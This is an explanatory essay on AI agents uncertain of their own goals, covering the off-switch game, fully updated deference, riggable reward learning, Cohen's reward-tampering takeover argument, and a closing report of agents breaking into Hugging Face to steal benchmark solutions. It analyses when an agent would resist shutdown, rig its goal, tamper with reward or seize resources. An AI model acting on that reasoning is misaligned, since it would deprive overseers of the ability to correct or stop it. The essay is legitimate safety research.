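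An agent that discounts the future because it might not survive, and is unsure how large that risk is, has an extra reason to seek safety. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 at every step while it survives, and it thinks the risk per step is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. Its expected total reward is 10 under the higher risk and 100 under the lower one, which averages to 55. The agent would therefore give up as much as 45 in expected reward for protection that guaranteed the lower risk. If the main danger were that people might switch it off, that protection could consist of stopping them. Such protection would not help an agent that discounts by 0.9 per step because its goal gives less weight to later rewards.

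Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) built this kind of uncertainty into a reinforcement learning agent in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*. The agent learned separate values for many discount factors and combined them in a weighted average. If the hazard rate has an exponential distribution with mean k, the average weight on a reward after t steps is 1/(1 + kt), which is called hyperbolic discounting.

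One test of this used an environment called Pathworld, where the agent chooses one of several paths and follows it until it reaches the end or dies. Path i takes i² steps and ends in a reward of i. The hazard rate in each episode is unknown to the agent, but its average is k = 0.05. An agent certain that it faced the average hazard would take path 3, which it would value at 3e<sup>−0.45</sup>, or about 1.91, more than any other path. An agent that accounts for its uncertainty does best on path 4 or 5, which are both worth about 2.22.

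The combined estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002 against the true values of the paths, compared with 0.566 for the best single discount factor. But this advantage depended on having the right distribution. When Fedus and colleagues drew the hazard from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the errors were 0.235 and 0.266.

The results in Atari games were less favourable to hyperbolic discounting itself. The agent that used it beat Rainbow, a strong standard agent, on 14 of 19 games, but another version that learned the same set of values and acted on a single discount factor did about equally well. Fedus and colleagues concluded that the improvement came from learning over several time horizons, which helped as an additional training task, rather than from acting on the mixture.

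### When impatience still decides

An agent with low credence in patience can act impatiently, but only up to a limited distance into the future. With 1% credence in the discount factor 0.99 and the rest in 0.9, the agent asks for about 20 after 30 steps in return for 1 now, close to the 23.6 that a fully impatient agent would ask for. The factor 0.99 accounts for half of the agent's weight on future reward after about 48 steps. By 100 steps, the agent asks for about 270, while a fully impatient agent would ask for about 37,600. Each further tenfold drop in the credence given to 0.99 delays the point of equal weight by about 24 steps.

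An agent offered only short commitments may never reach that point. Suppose resources grow by 20% every five steps, and an agent with equal credence in both discount factors can commit 1 unit for a fixed period. For a period of five steps, it would need a payoff of 1.30 but would get only 1.20, so it declines, as an impatient agent would. It still declines at 20 steps, where it would need 2.13 and get 2.07. At 25 steps it would need 2.35 and get 2.49, so it accepts.

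The risk of losing an investment while waiting can cancel the effect of patience. The agent with equal credence accepts an investment that pays 5 after 30 steps, because it needs only 2.56. But if there is a 5% risk at each step that someone takes the investment away, it has only a 21% chance of lasting 30 steps. The agent would then need a payoff of about 11.9, and even an agent certain of the factor 0.99 would need 6.3. Both would turn the investment down unless they could lower the risk cheaply enough, for example by paying for better locks.

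## The off-switch game when the unknown goal is the agent's own

If an agent is unsure of its goal, a person's attempt to switch it off may be a sign that its plan is bad for that goal. This would give the agent a reason to allow the shutdown instead of resisting it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built this idea into the off-switch game, in which a robot serves a human without knowing exactly what she wants. An agent unsure of its own goal can play the same game, but the person at the switch may not share that goal.

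### Booking a hotel

The robot in the game can take an action at once, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and letting the human approve it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

Suppose the human is rational, meaning she approves the action unless U is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to her is then never worse for the robot than either alternative, and is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. The human stops only the bad actions, so the robot avoids every loss without giving up any gain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the value of free information, the subject of Good's theorem.

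Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, gives an example in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Rob, an AI assistant, is considering an expensive hotel for Alice and thinks its value to her is uniformly distributed between −40 and 60. Neth adds a second hotel that Rob is more confident about.

| | First hotel | Second hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Possible values to Alice | −40 to 60 | −10 to 90 |
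| Value of booking without asking | 10 | 40 |
| Chance that Alice approves | 60% | 90% |
| Average value if she approves | 30 | 45 |
| Value of deferring | 18 | 40.5 |

Deferring is worth 8 for the first hotel because it avoids a 40% chance of an average loss of 20. For the second hotel it is worth only 0.5.

The robot gains from deferring to the human only if the human's decision depends on U. If lightning triggered the off-switch, the robot would do at least as well by choosing for itself. The same is true if the robot is certain of U and thinks the human might make a mistake. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off-switch.

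Designers also can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In the same paper's simulations, exaggerating the robot's uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

### When Alice's answer may be wrong

Neth changes the game so that Alice's answer has a probability ε of not matching her preferences. For the second hotel, deferring is then worth

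$$40.5(1-\varepsilon)-0.5\,\varepsilon=40.5-41\varepsilon$$

which is less than 40 if ε is above about 1.2%. Rob should then book without asking. For the first hotel, deferring is worth 18 − 26ε, so Rob should defer unless the error rate is above about 31%. The more confident Rob is in its plan, the fewer errors it will tolerate, and Neth notes that a similar example exists for any error rate above zero.

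Such errors could have many causes. For example, the line might be noisy, or Alice might lie, deceive herself or answer strategically. Designers could try to make Rob ignore these possibilities, but Neth thinks this would make it worse at tasks that require an accurate model of people, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

Some human errors weaken the case for deferring more than others. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, treat a fallible human as a rational one who sometimes has the opposite utility function, and let the error rate differ between good and bad actions. If Alice rejects a good hotel with probability e₁ and approves a bad one with probability e₂, deferring on the second hotel is worth 40.5(1 − e₁) − 0.5e₂. If e₁ is zero, Rob should defer even if Alice approves 99% of bad hotels. But if she rejects 1.3% of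 good ones, deferring is worse than booking.

Rob satisfies all the assumptions of Good's theorem in this example, so it should still be willing to hear Alice's answer. But deferring also commits Rob to following that answer. At an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth about 39.7. Hearing the answer and then choosing freely is worth 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever Alice said.

Neth accepts that a robot with reasonable credences can be rational to ignore an answer that is probably mistaken. But he points out that the game was meant to avoid having to specify human preferences correctly in a reward function. Specifying the right initial credences about those preferences is presumably just as hard. In his example, the robot Rob has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If Rob is confident in the plan and has some doubt about whether people's answers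 reflect their preferences, it may go ahead without asking.

### Agents that prefer not to listen

Some agents may not want to hear the answer, because Good's theorem does not apply to them. Neth discusses agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes, as in the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility. To value a gamble, such an agent starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. Let this function be the square of the probability.

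Suppose booking a hotel is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −10 otherwise. The agent values it at −10 + 0.8² × 20 = 2.8, so it books. Now suppose it can first get free advice that is right 70% of the time. If the advice is negative, the agent's credence that the hotel is good falls to 63%, and it prefers to do nothing. If it takes the advice, it will therefore end up with 10 with probability 0.56, −10 with probability 0.06, and 0 otherwise. It values this at

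$$-10+0.94^2\times10+0.56^2\times10\approx1.97$$

so it would rather book without hearing the advice. An agent that maximized ordinary expected utility would lose nothing by listening, because it would book either way.

Agents that have a range of credences instead of a single number can also prefer to avoid information. Designers could avoid building either kind of agent, but Neth replies that many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity and may want AI systems to share their attitudes.

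Even an agent that maximizes expected utility might not be certain that it will update its credences correctly, because exact updating is computationally intractable in general and a physical machine can malfunction. Neth argues that any probability of updating incorrectly makes it rational to refuse free information in some situations. An agent that is unsure of its own goal seems unlikely to be certain that it will update correctly.

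### Errors in the robot's model

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and infers the human's preferences from them. If the human always gives the best order, the best robot always obeys. If she sometimes makes mistakes, a robot with an accurate model of her can do better by sometimes disobeying. As it learns more, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

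Errors in the model can undo this advantage. When Milli and colleagues removed some of the things the human cared about from the robot's model, the robot became less obedient than it should have been and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made it more obedient and caused no lasting harm. They therefore recommend models with more features. They also suggest that the robot obey every order for an initial period, then keep obeying if its model fails to explain those orders.

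Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a programming error can remove an AI's incentive to accept shutdown. In his example, a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the human, depending on something that only she knows. There is a 10% chance that the AI's reward function has a sign error, which makes the AI value the action at 2 or 54. The faulty AI doesn't know which value is correct, but both are positive, so an order to shut down gives it no reason to stop. The action causes a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5, and the human can never gain more than 2, so no strategy available to her has a positive expected value.

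Programming the AI to obey shutdown orders raises her expected utility to 0.9, but this fails if the AI can avoid the situations in which the button works. Carey also considers rewarding the AI for shutting down. Too large a reward makes even a working AI shut down, and a reward that exactly compensates it for shutting down fails if avoiding the button brings even a tiny benefit. He notes that mistaken initial credences can cause the same problems, and he recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that the AI has no incentive to remove.

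An agent can therefore have many candidate goals and still have no reason to defer, if all of them favour its plan. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour, but an objection to paperclips would not be evidence that its plan is wrong.

### Two players with different information

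The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give each player some private information. In their main example, an AI has code that could delete files on a human's computer. Only the human knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the AI knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

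| Value of running the code | Written for version 1.0 | Written for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Human has version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Human has version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always defers, the human should approve only if she has version 2.0, which gives an expected value of 1. They do better, with an expected value of 7/4, if the AI runs code for version 1.0 without asking and defers only when the code is for version 2.0. This is true even though the human is perfectly rational and both players have the same goal.

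Garber and colleagues prove that a player who knows everything relevant that the other knows can make the decision alone without any loss. When neither player knows that much, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the best AI always defers if the human knows only the first digit of her version number, but if she knows the full number, the AI does better by running one type of code without asking. Letting the AI send the human an additional message can also make it defer less.

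This matters for agents that are unsure of their own goals, because their overseers may know more about those goals while the agents know more about the world. Neither side then knows everything the other knows, so the result that an AI can always defer no longer applies.

### What a veto has to show

Now let U be the value of the action to the agent's own goal, relative to shutdown, and let V be the event that the human vetoes it. The agent's expected utility from acting is

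$$\mathbb E[U]=P(V)\,\mathbb E[U\mid V]+P(\text{approval})\,\mathbb E[U\mid\text{approval}]$$

Deferring keeps the second term and replaces the first with 0. The difference is therefore

$$\text{deferring}-\text{acting}=-P(V)\,\mathbb E[U\mid V]$$

Deferring beats acting only if the agent expects the action to be bad for its own goal given that the human vetoes it. For deferring to also beat switching itself off, the action must be good for that goal on average when the human approves. The original game guarantees both because a rational human judges the action by the same U that the agent is maximizing.

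Suppose instead that Rob has credence c that its goal is to satisfy Alice, and otherwise its goal is something unrelated, such as earning commission. Under the unrelated goal, the hotel's value has the same distribution but does not depend on Alice's preferences. For the first hotel, deferring is worth 18 if Rob's goal is to satisfy Alice. If its goal is commission, deferring is worth only 6, because bookings are worth 10 on average and Alice blocks 40% of them. Deferring is better than booking if 18c + 6(1 − c) > 10, which means c must be above 1/3. For the second hotel, c must be above 8/9.

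Rob needs even more confidence to defer if the alternative goal is opposed to Alice's. Suppose each hotel's value under that goal is 20 minus its value to Alice. She then approves the hotels that are worse for the alternative goal, and deferring on the first hotel is worth −6 under it. Rob should defer only if c is above 2/3.

### How much correlation deference needs

We can express the same condition as a correlation. Let H measure human approval, with a normal distribution around zero, and suppose humans veto the action whenever H is negative. Let the agent's payoff have a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and let its correlation with H be ρ. On average, H is about 0.80 standard deviations below its mean when humans veto the action, so

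$$\mathbb E[U\mid V]\approx m-0.80\,\rho s$$

If m is positive, the agent would act if it couldn't defer. Deferring is better if this expression is negative, which requires

$$\rho>1.25\,\frac{m}{s}$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for normally distributed beliefs that gives the same threshold here. If m is negative, the agent would otherwise switch itself off, and the same condition holds with |m| in place of m.

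When m is above about 0.8s, no correlation is high enough. Humans in this model veto half of all proposals, including many that are good for the agent's goal. If they veto fewer proposals, each veto is stronger evidence. Raising the mean of H above zero lowers the veto rate, and the table gives the required correlation for different veto rates.

| m/s | Humans veto 50% | Humans veto 16% | Humans veto 2% |
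|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 1 | impossible | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| 2 | impossible | impossible | 0.84 |

Averaging over candidate goals makes deference easier because it reduces m without reducing s. For example, the earlier agent with 100 independent candidate goals and no prospect of learning its own gained about 0.024 on average by staying on, but the gain varied between candidates with a standard deviation of about 0.41. If humans veto half the time, this agent should accept their veto if the correlation is above roughly 0.07. An agent certain of its goal and its payoff has an s of zero, so no veto can change its decision.

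The correlation ρ depends on the agent's beliefs about how its goal relates to human values. Suppose the agent has credence p that its goal assigns actions the same values humans do, credence r that it assigns them the opposite values, and the remaining credence in unrelated goals, with the same m and s in every case. The correlation is p − r. If p is 50% and r is 20%, ρ is 0.3, and the agent should defer only if m is less than about 0.24s.

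### When people know the goal better

Humans could know an AI's goal better than the AI does. They may have records of its training, tests of many copies in different situations, and tools for examining its internal workings, while the AI might have no memory of being trained. How well current language models know themselves is a separate, empirical question.

A human's veto can be a poor guide for the agent even when the human knows the agent's goal well. If overseers know what the agent wants and dislike it, they will tend to veto the actions that serve its goal best. Their approval is then negatively correlated with how well an action serves the goal, so a veto suggests that the agent should have acted. Overseers who know nothing about the agent's goal could be better guides if their own preferences happened to resemble it.

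If overseers know the agent's goal and want the agent to achieve it, they could also tell the agent what it is. An agent that maximizes expected utility and trusts their report would usually rather be told the goal than be subject to a veto, because it could then choose the best action for that goal instead of being limited to the proposed action or shutdown. So the overseers' better knowledge gives the agent a reason to ask them about its goal, but not necessarily to obey them.

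### Learning first and deferring to nobody

This is the basis of an objection called the problem of fully updated deference. It comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and appears in *updated deference*, an article on the website Arbital. The article describes an AI that has three possible true utility functions and expects humans to understand them better than it does. If the humans move to shut it down, the AI can infer that it has been pursuing the wrong function. It may then prefer shutdown, after which the humans will pursue the right one themselves.

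Suppose the three candidate goals are equally likely, and that perfectly satisfying the right one is worth 1 and pursuing a wrong one is worth 0. If the AI picks a goal now, its expected value is 1/3. Shutdown is worth 0.6 if humans would then achieve 60% of what is possible under the right goal. But the AI could also avoid shutdown, study the humans to work out which goal is right, and then pursue that goal itself. This is better than shutdown if the AI thinks it has more than a 60% chance of identifying the right goal.

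An AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the human's decision about the off-switch is the only source of information. They note in their conclusion that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn more, and only then decide whether to act.

One could try to prevent the AI from learning too much. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that an assistant that infers a human's goal from her actions can remain uncertain even if she acts perfectly, because the same action can be best under two goals. If that action is the only best one under both, observing it provides no evidence about which goal she has.

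The Arbital article argues that such uncertainty does not solve the problem. If human behaviour is no evidence about the right goal, the AI has little reason to think that humans will pursue that goal well after shutdown. If humans can do something that is good under all the remaining candidate goals, the AI can probably find something even better. And if no further evidence could settle the question, the AI will maximize the average of the remaining candidates, like an agent that will never learn its goal. According to the article, the AI would need to believe that its own reasoning will still lead to the wrong goal after accounting for all the evidence, including the humans' attempt to stop it. Nobody had found a satisfactory way to build such an agent.

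### A veto that ends the agent

In the basic game, a veto costs the robot only the proposed action. A permanent shutdown also removes everything the agent might have achieved later. If its later choices are worth W on average whether or not it takes this action, and humans ignore W when deciding, deferring beats acting only if

$$\mathbb E[U\mid V]<-W$$

In the cases where Alice would veto the first hotel, booking it would be worth −20 to her on average. If her veto also ends Rob's service, and Rob expects later bookings to be worth more than 20, it should book this hotel without asking. Rob does not have this incentive if a veto only cancels the booking or pauses Rob until the next one.

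If Alice also considered the later bookings and switched Rob off only when the total was negative, the original theorem would apply again. But for the theorem to apply to an agent with its own goal, the overseer would have to consider how much the agent could advance that goal in the future, which humans may have no reason to do.

The loss is especially large for an agent that expects to learn its goal. In the example with 100 candidate goals, expecting to learn raises the average gain from staying on to 0.25, with a standard deviation of about 0.35. By the normal approximation, the correlation the agent needs to accept a permanent shutdown rises from about 0.07 to about 0.9. An agent that would otherwise accept a fairly uninformative veto can therefore require a nearly perfect one if it expects to learn its goal.

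*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) derives a related result from assumptions about how an agent ranks uncertain outcomes. An agent will either prevent or cause its own shutdown, depending on which it expects to do more good.

### How Russell's side can reply

Russell and his colleagues can reply that a robot should not defer forever. If it has fully learned what people want and knows everything relevant that they know, shutting it down would only prevent it from helping them. Milli and colleagues, who include Russell, think that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that until then designers should give them models broad enough to err on the side of obedience. A robot with such a model would keep learning from human corrections instead of becoming confident too early.

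This is a good answer if the robot's candidate goals include what people really want and it interprets the evidence correctly. The fully updated deference objection is that we don't know how to guarantee this. Garber and colleagues, including Russell, add that a payoff function may not capture everything humans care about, so an AI that resists shutdown to maximize it could still do something they don't want.

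*The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, an assistant that helps people in the video game Minecraft while uncertain which of more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals they have. This suggests that explicit uncertainty about a very large number of goals is workable in at least one setting. But AssistanceZero is trying to discover a human's goal, so its success does not show that an agent would accept shutdown while investigating its own goal.

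The reply is weakest for an agent that is uncertain about its own goal. Russell's robot becomes more useful to humans when it learns everything about what they want, but an agent that learns everything about its own goal could discover that it wants something humans would veto, and it would then lose its reason to defer. Other proposals do not rely on uncertainty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task. *The Oversight Game* also mentions work by Nayebi (2025), who ranks objectives in a strict order of priority and proves that an agent can remain open to correction without being uncertain about preferences.

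## Agents that can investigate or influence what their goal is

In the delayed specification game, the message about the goal arrives regardless of what the agent does. An agent that had to find out its goal for itself might read its training records, run experiments or ask people. Its actions would then affect how soon it learned its goal, and perhaps which goal it ended up with. This can give it a reason to seek power over the source of its evidence.

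In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) proposed an agent that learns its goal from experience. He objected that reinforcement learning produces agents that maximize expected reward, which is not what people want from them. His alternative, the value learner, starts with a pool of possible utility functions, and its designers specify what counts as evidence about which one is right. The agent weights each function by its probability given the interaction history, which is the record of the agent's own actions and observations (*Value learners and wireheading*).

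Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, write the value of a policy π for an agent that learns its reward function as

$$V(\pi)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R(h)$$

where h is a complete history and R(h) is the total reward of that history under the candidate goal R. The agent's final credence in each goal, P(R | h), depends on the history, and the history includes the agent's own actions. An agent that maximizes V can therefore gain in two ways. It can do better by its candidate goals, or it can act so that it ends up with high credence in a goal that is easy to satisfy.

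### Investigation that only uncovers facts

Suppose first that the agent's goal depends only on facts it cannot change, such as what happened during its training. Investigation can then reveal the goal but not change it. By Good's theorem, learning about the goal never makes the agent worse off in expectation, if we ignore the time and resources the investigation uses.

Even this agent has a new reason to gather resources. For example, the robot that waits in the Hall until it learns its goal has a mean reward of 0.5 per step and a POWER of 3/4. At γ = 0.99, the formula for waiting gives about 0.62 per step if the robot has a 1% chance of learning its goal at each step, and about 0.73 if it has a 10% chance. The robot would therefore give up as much as 0.10 per step for computers or access to records that raised its chance from 1% to 10%, even if they were useless for all of its candidate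 goals.

A temporary shutdown is also worse for this robot than for one waiting for a message, because it delays the investigation and everything that depends on it.

### Learning that an agent can influence or rig

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the other possibility with a child deciding between two careers. The child asks one parent, and the answer determines whether the child's reward function rewards becoming a banker or becoming a doctor. The banker goal is easier to satisfy, so it yields a reward of 10, while the doctor goal yields 1.

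They call a learning process uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on the environment, and the agent's actions merely help it work out which environment it is in. Writing μ for a possible environment, this means

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

Unriggability is a weaker condition. A process is unriggable if the expected average of the candidate goals, weighted by the credences the agent will end up with, is the same for every policy at every point in the history. Otherwise it is riggable. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse is not true. The child's case can be uninfluenceable, unriggable but influenceable, or riggable, depending on what the child believes about the parents.

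| What the child believes | Type of learning | What choosing a parent does |
|---|---|---|
| Both will say "banker" or both will say "doctor", with equal probability | Uninfluenceable | Nothing, since either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | Unriggable but influenceable | Settles the goal if the parents disagree, but the child can't tell in which direction |
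| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | Lets the child pick the goal |

In the riggable case, the child asks the mother and gets a reward of 10 instead of 1. Suppose asking her reduces the reward by 1 under both goals. The child still asks her, because 9 is more than 1. But asking the father would have given 10 instead of 9 under the banker goal and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor goal, so the child has chosen an action that is worse under every goal it could have.

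Armstrong and colleagues prove that a learning process is riggable if and only if one can replace its reward functions, without changing its structure, so that the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty in this way. The best policy for an unriggable process therefore never makes such a sacrifice.

Unriggable learning can still go wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play White or Black at chess, and normally the agent wants its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it will want its own side to lose. Whether or not it reverses the rule, it has a 50% chance of wanting White to win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the rule.

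Armstrong and colleagues also prove that if the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same best policies. However, the uninfluenceable process may involve strange goals. For the child whose parents toss coins, one such goal is 1.5 times the banker reward minus 0.5 times the doctor reward.

### Pointless questions and avoided ones

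Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a gridworld version of the child's problem. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1 under either goal. Reaching a pile of money gives a reward of 10 under the banker goal, and reaching a stethoscope gives a reward of 1 under the doctor goal. The agent assigns each goal a probability of one half until it visits a parent. They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared each agent with another whose goal was defined as whatever the mother would say if asked.

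When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the first agent walked to the mother before collecting the money, for a total of 9.5. The other agent already knew what she would say, so it went straight to the money and got 9.9.

When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the first agent avoided them. By not asking, it kept a credence of one half in the banker goal, so it pursued money and expected 4.9. Under the doctor goal it got −0.1, while the other agent got 0.9. The first agent's choice not to ask doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which assumes that learning leaves the utilities unchanged.

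Defining the goal by what the mother would say is one example of a general remedy, which Armstrong and colleagues compare to telling the agent to maximize the reward that people would have written in an envelope if they had never turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but it would learn nothing from that about what people would otherwise have written. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong 2015) had earlier described an "indifferent" agent that also avoids the problem.

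The remedy would require designers to get a great deal right in advance because, according to Armstrong and colleagues, a process that people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers would also have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for the agent to use them.

### What influence does to the pull toward power

For an agent in state s, the values of choosing a goal, being told it and never learning it always come in the same order:

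$$\max_R V^*_R(s)\;\ge\;\mathbb E_R\big[V^*_R(s)\big]\;\ge\;\max_\pi\mathbb E_R\big[V^\pi_R(s)\big]$$

The first inequality holds because the best of several numbers is at least their average. The second is the familiar comparison between the observer's average and the agent's best.

The effect on shutdown depends on when the agent can influence its goal. Suppose the agent has n candidate goals and faces the earlier choice between shutdown and three end states, with independent uniform rewards. If it must stay on to choose its goal, staying on lets it pick the highest of 3n rewards, while shutdown is still worth 1/2 on average. If it can choose its goal before deciding whether to shut down, it could also adopt the goal that gives shutdown the highest reward, making shutdown worth n/(n + 1) on average.

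| Average gain from staying on | 4 candidate goals | 100 candidate goals |
|---|---|---|
| Never learns its goal | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Will be told its goal | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Can choose its goal only if it stays on | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Can choose its goal before deciding | 0.12 | 0.007 |

If an agent has 100 candidate goals, being able to choose among them can double what it gains from staying on or almost eliminate that gain. An agent that can make itself want to be off has little reason to resist being switched off. However, a goal that is easy to satisfy at first can still give the agent a reason to keep gathering resources.

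### The box and the camera

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that advanced agents that learn their goals from reward will end up with such a goal. They explain the argument with an example in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for The Conversation. A magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. An agent sees the number through a camera and receives it as reward.

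Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has experienced. Its reward might match the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding paper with a different number in front of the camera. The agent will then record the number on the paper as its reward, so the box hypothesis no longer fits its history.

The full argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen, in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, defends one at a time:

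1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does. It will therefore think of the camera hypothesis.
2. The agent understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts on them rationally. Cohen thinks this could fail for agents that designers keep close to imitating humans.
3. The agent has no strong initial bias against the camera hypothesis. An agent that has only ever played chess might have one, because a world that is just a chessboard is much simpler to describe than a world with a computer in it that simulates chess. Cohen expects such a bias to be less likely in agents that work in the real world.
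4. Testing the hypotheses costs little under both of them.
5. If nobody can find even a theoretical argument that an achievement is impossible, an agent with enough available actions can probably manage it. Here the achievement is gaining control of the signal. Cohen suggests that sealing the agent in a room with its human operator might defeat this assumption.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at any game that it is possible to win. People who tried to stop it would therefore probably lose.

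The first four assumptions explain why the agent would run the test. Suppose its ordinary work earns 0.6 per step, and the test takes one step in which it earns nothing. If the camera hypothesis is correct, the agent can hold the reading at 1 from then on, which gains 0.4 per step. With credence q in the camera hypothesis, it should run the test if

$$0.4\,q\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}>0.6$$

At γ = 0.99, a credence of 1.5% is enough for the agent to run the test. At γ = 0.9 it needs about 17%, and below γ = 0.6 it never does. This is why Cohen thinks short-sighted agents are a plausible exception to the fourth assumption, although he expects many developers to want agents that plan further ahead.

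### Securing the signal

Once the agent accepts the camera hypothesis, Cohen and colleagues expect it to devote everything it can to keeping the reading at 1. Asteroids, cosmic rays or people might damage the camera, and using more energy can always reduce that risk a little further. The agent would then compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth, and by the sixth assumption it would win.

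The gains from the last of these precautions would be tiny. At γ = 0.99, a reading of 1 at every step gives a discounted total of 100, and a one-in-a-million risk of losing the camera at each step lowers this by about 0.01. But an agent that wants nothing except the reading has enough reason to take energy that people need to survive, even for a gain of 0.01.

A little remaining doubt could prevent the catastrophe. Suppose the agent still gives the box hypothesis a credence of e, and that taking the energy would lower the number on the box from 0.6 to 0 forever. The agent would then expect to lose about 60e and gain about 0.01, so a credence of 0.02% would be enough to stop it. The catastrophe therefore requires the test to leave the agent with almost no doubt, at least while the two goals are on this common scale.

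Whether it would do so depends on what the agent takes reward to be. A standard reinforcement learning agent is supposed to maximize the recorded number, so the number on the paper would count as reward. A value learner could instead treat the recorded number as fallible evidence about what its designers wanted. It would then have no reason to trust the number on the paper, because that number wouldn't reflect what they wanted.

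Cohen and colleagues reply that the value learner faces a similar ambiguity. It may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied people, and no observation can refute this. In his essay, Cohen extends the point to other evidence, such as human demonstrations, because the agent can always consider the hypothesis that its goal is to control the physical process that delivers the evidence. This shows that evidence could not rule the hypothesis out, but not that the agent would give it 99.98% of its credence. A designer who could give the agent a modest and lasting credence in the intended goal would block the last step of the argument. The third assumption makes this harder, because the agent must have that credence before it sees any evidence.

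*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) proposes design principles intended to remove an agent's reasons to tamper with its reward. In one design, the agent evaluates future events by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by changing that function. Cohen objects that such an agent could still tamper with the observations fed into the function, and that the paper's solution to this requires the agent to already know its environment, which nobody can arrange in the real world.

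### Whether trained agents aim at reward

A more basic objection is that training with reward need not produce an agent that wants reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a person rewards a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin, the reward strengthens the robot's tendencies to recognize rubbish and pick it up. The robot may later work out that the button causes the reinforcement, but it has never been reinforced for thinking about the button, so it has no particular reason to press it.

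Turner adds that most goals would give the robot a reason not to press the button. A robot that cares about clearing up rubbish can foresee that pressing the button would make it care about button-pressing, and that the rubbish would then not get cleared up. He also points out that selecting agents for high reward does not guarantee that they will want reward, just as evolution selected people for reproductive success without making it their main aim. He later limited the essay's claims to model-free policy-gradient training, which adjusts an agent's behaviour directly without giving it an explicit model of its environment.

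Cohen accepts that an agent could become superhuman at chess by trying to win, without thinking about reward. But he imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to form hypotheses about what earns points, test them and act on the results, which amounts to deliberately optimizing reward. He argues that a capable agent that found this strategy worked would consider using it elsewhere and find that it works there too.

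This is a good argument that capable agents will model where their rewards come from, but a weaker one that they will value reward above everything else. An agent could treat the points in an unfamiliar game as evidence of what counts as success there, without caring about the memory cell that stores them. Cohen's reply also works only if the agent's training included situations where taking over the signal, and not just learning from it, would have increased its reward.

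Even if Turner is right, the robot may want control of the button. His essay quotes Quintin Pope as saying that an AI would probably want this control to prevent changes to its values that it didn't endorse. Pope calls this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. An agent that is unsure of its goal has a reason to take the button away if it thinks each press gives it a new goal, but if it thinks each press reveals something about the goal it already has, it should want the presses to continue and to be accurate.

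### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI working on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gave the early explanation that the agents broke in to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR, which evaluates AI systems, then spent six days investigating at OpenAI with help from Redwood Research and published its report in August.

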